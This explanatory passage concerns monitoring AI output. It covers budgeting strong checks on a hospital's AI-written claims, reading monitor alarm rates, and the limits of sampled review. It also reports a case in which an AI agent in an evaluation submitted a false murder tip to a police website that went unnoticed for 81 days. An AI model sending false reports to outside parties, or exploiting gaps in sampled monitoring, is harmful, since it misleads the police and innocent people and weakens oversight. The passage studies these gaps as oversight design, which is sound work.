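The earlier rule for when a check is worth its cost can set the amount in step 1. Suppose a strong check costs the hospital $50, and 1% of claims with reassuring scores from the monitor are wrong. Checking such a claim is worthwhile if an error would cost more than $5,000. The 1% has to come from past strong checks, because the monitor's scores may be wrong.

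Identifying these claims by type is probably safer than relying on a probe for high stakes, which could miss more than half of them. The hospital could list licences, prices, and any order above a certain size.

Suppose the hospital now gets 50 reports a month, each with 40 claims, and still has time for five strong checks per report. It could divide its 250 checks like this:

| Reason for checking | Claims in the group | Strong checks |
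|---|---|---|
| High stakes (two claims per report) | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by the monitor (5% of the others) | 95 | 95 |
| Random share of the rest (3%) | 1,805 | 55 |

The random checks estimate how often the monitor misses errors, and they give anyone who knows the other rules a reason not to falsify the remaining claims. The hospital would make 660 random checks over a year. Finding no errors would suggest that fewer than about 0.5% of the claims in this group were wrong, if nothing else had changed. That is good enough for background claims but not for rare and serious errors, so the hospital also needs planted tests and incident reports.

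The hospital can track the monitor's alarm rate without any strong checks. If errors are independent, the monitor should usually raise between 76 and 114 flags a month. But errors in the same report often have the same cause, so the normal range is probably wider, and the hospital should estimate it from past months.

If the number of flags rises to 150, the flags and the high-stakes claims will use up all 250 checks, leaving no time for random checks in the month when something seems to have changed. The hospital should keep some reviewing time in reserve, or ask for fewer reports until it finds the cause.

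A fall in the number of flags also deserves attention, because it might mean that the AI system is making fewer mistakes or that the monitor has stopped detecting them. If there are only 40 flags, the hospital can use the 55 spare checks to double its random checks and find out which.

But a steady alarm rate doesn't show that the monitor is working. In the example with 100,000 actions, most of the 483 flags are false alarms. If the monitor caught only 40 dangerous actions instead of 83, the total would fall to about 440, a drop that could almost be due to chance. The decline would be much clearer in planted tests, where the share caught would fall from 83% to 40%.

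### A false tip to the police

How soon a check happens can matter as much as whether it happens. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

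The police then found the tip in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and reports that the cases found had minimal real-world impact. If the tip had reached a detective, they might have spent weeks on it or questioned an innocent person before anyone knew it was false.

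Late detection also gives an agent time to repeat a mistake. If an agent submits one false form a week, a monitor that alerts someone within half an hour can limit the total to one. If the mistake went undetected for 81 days, the agent would submit about 12.

Anthropic had acknowledged in August that, apart from some high-risk tests, it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, and only afterwards. A company that reviews 5% of its records this way has a 95% chance of missing a single false tip. By then, Anthropic had also introduced a classifier for some of its tests that blocks attempts to break out of the test environment before they run and alerts a person. But that classifier looks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access, so it might not catch a model filling in a form on a web page it was told to use.

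A rule based on stakes could have caught the tip before the police site received it. Few ordinary tasks require an agent to send information to the police, so a company could require a person to approve every such submission without adding much work.
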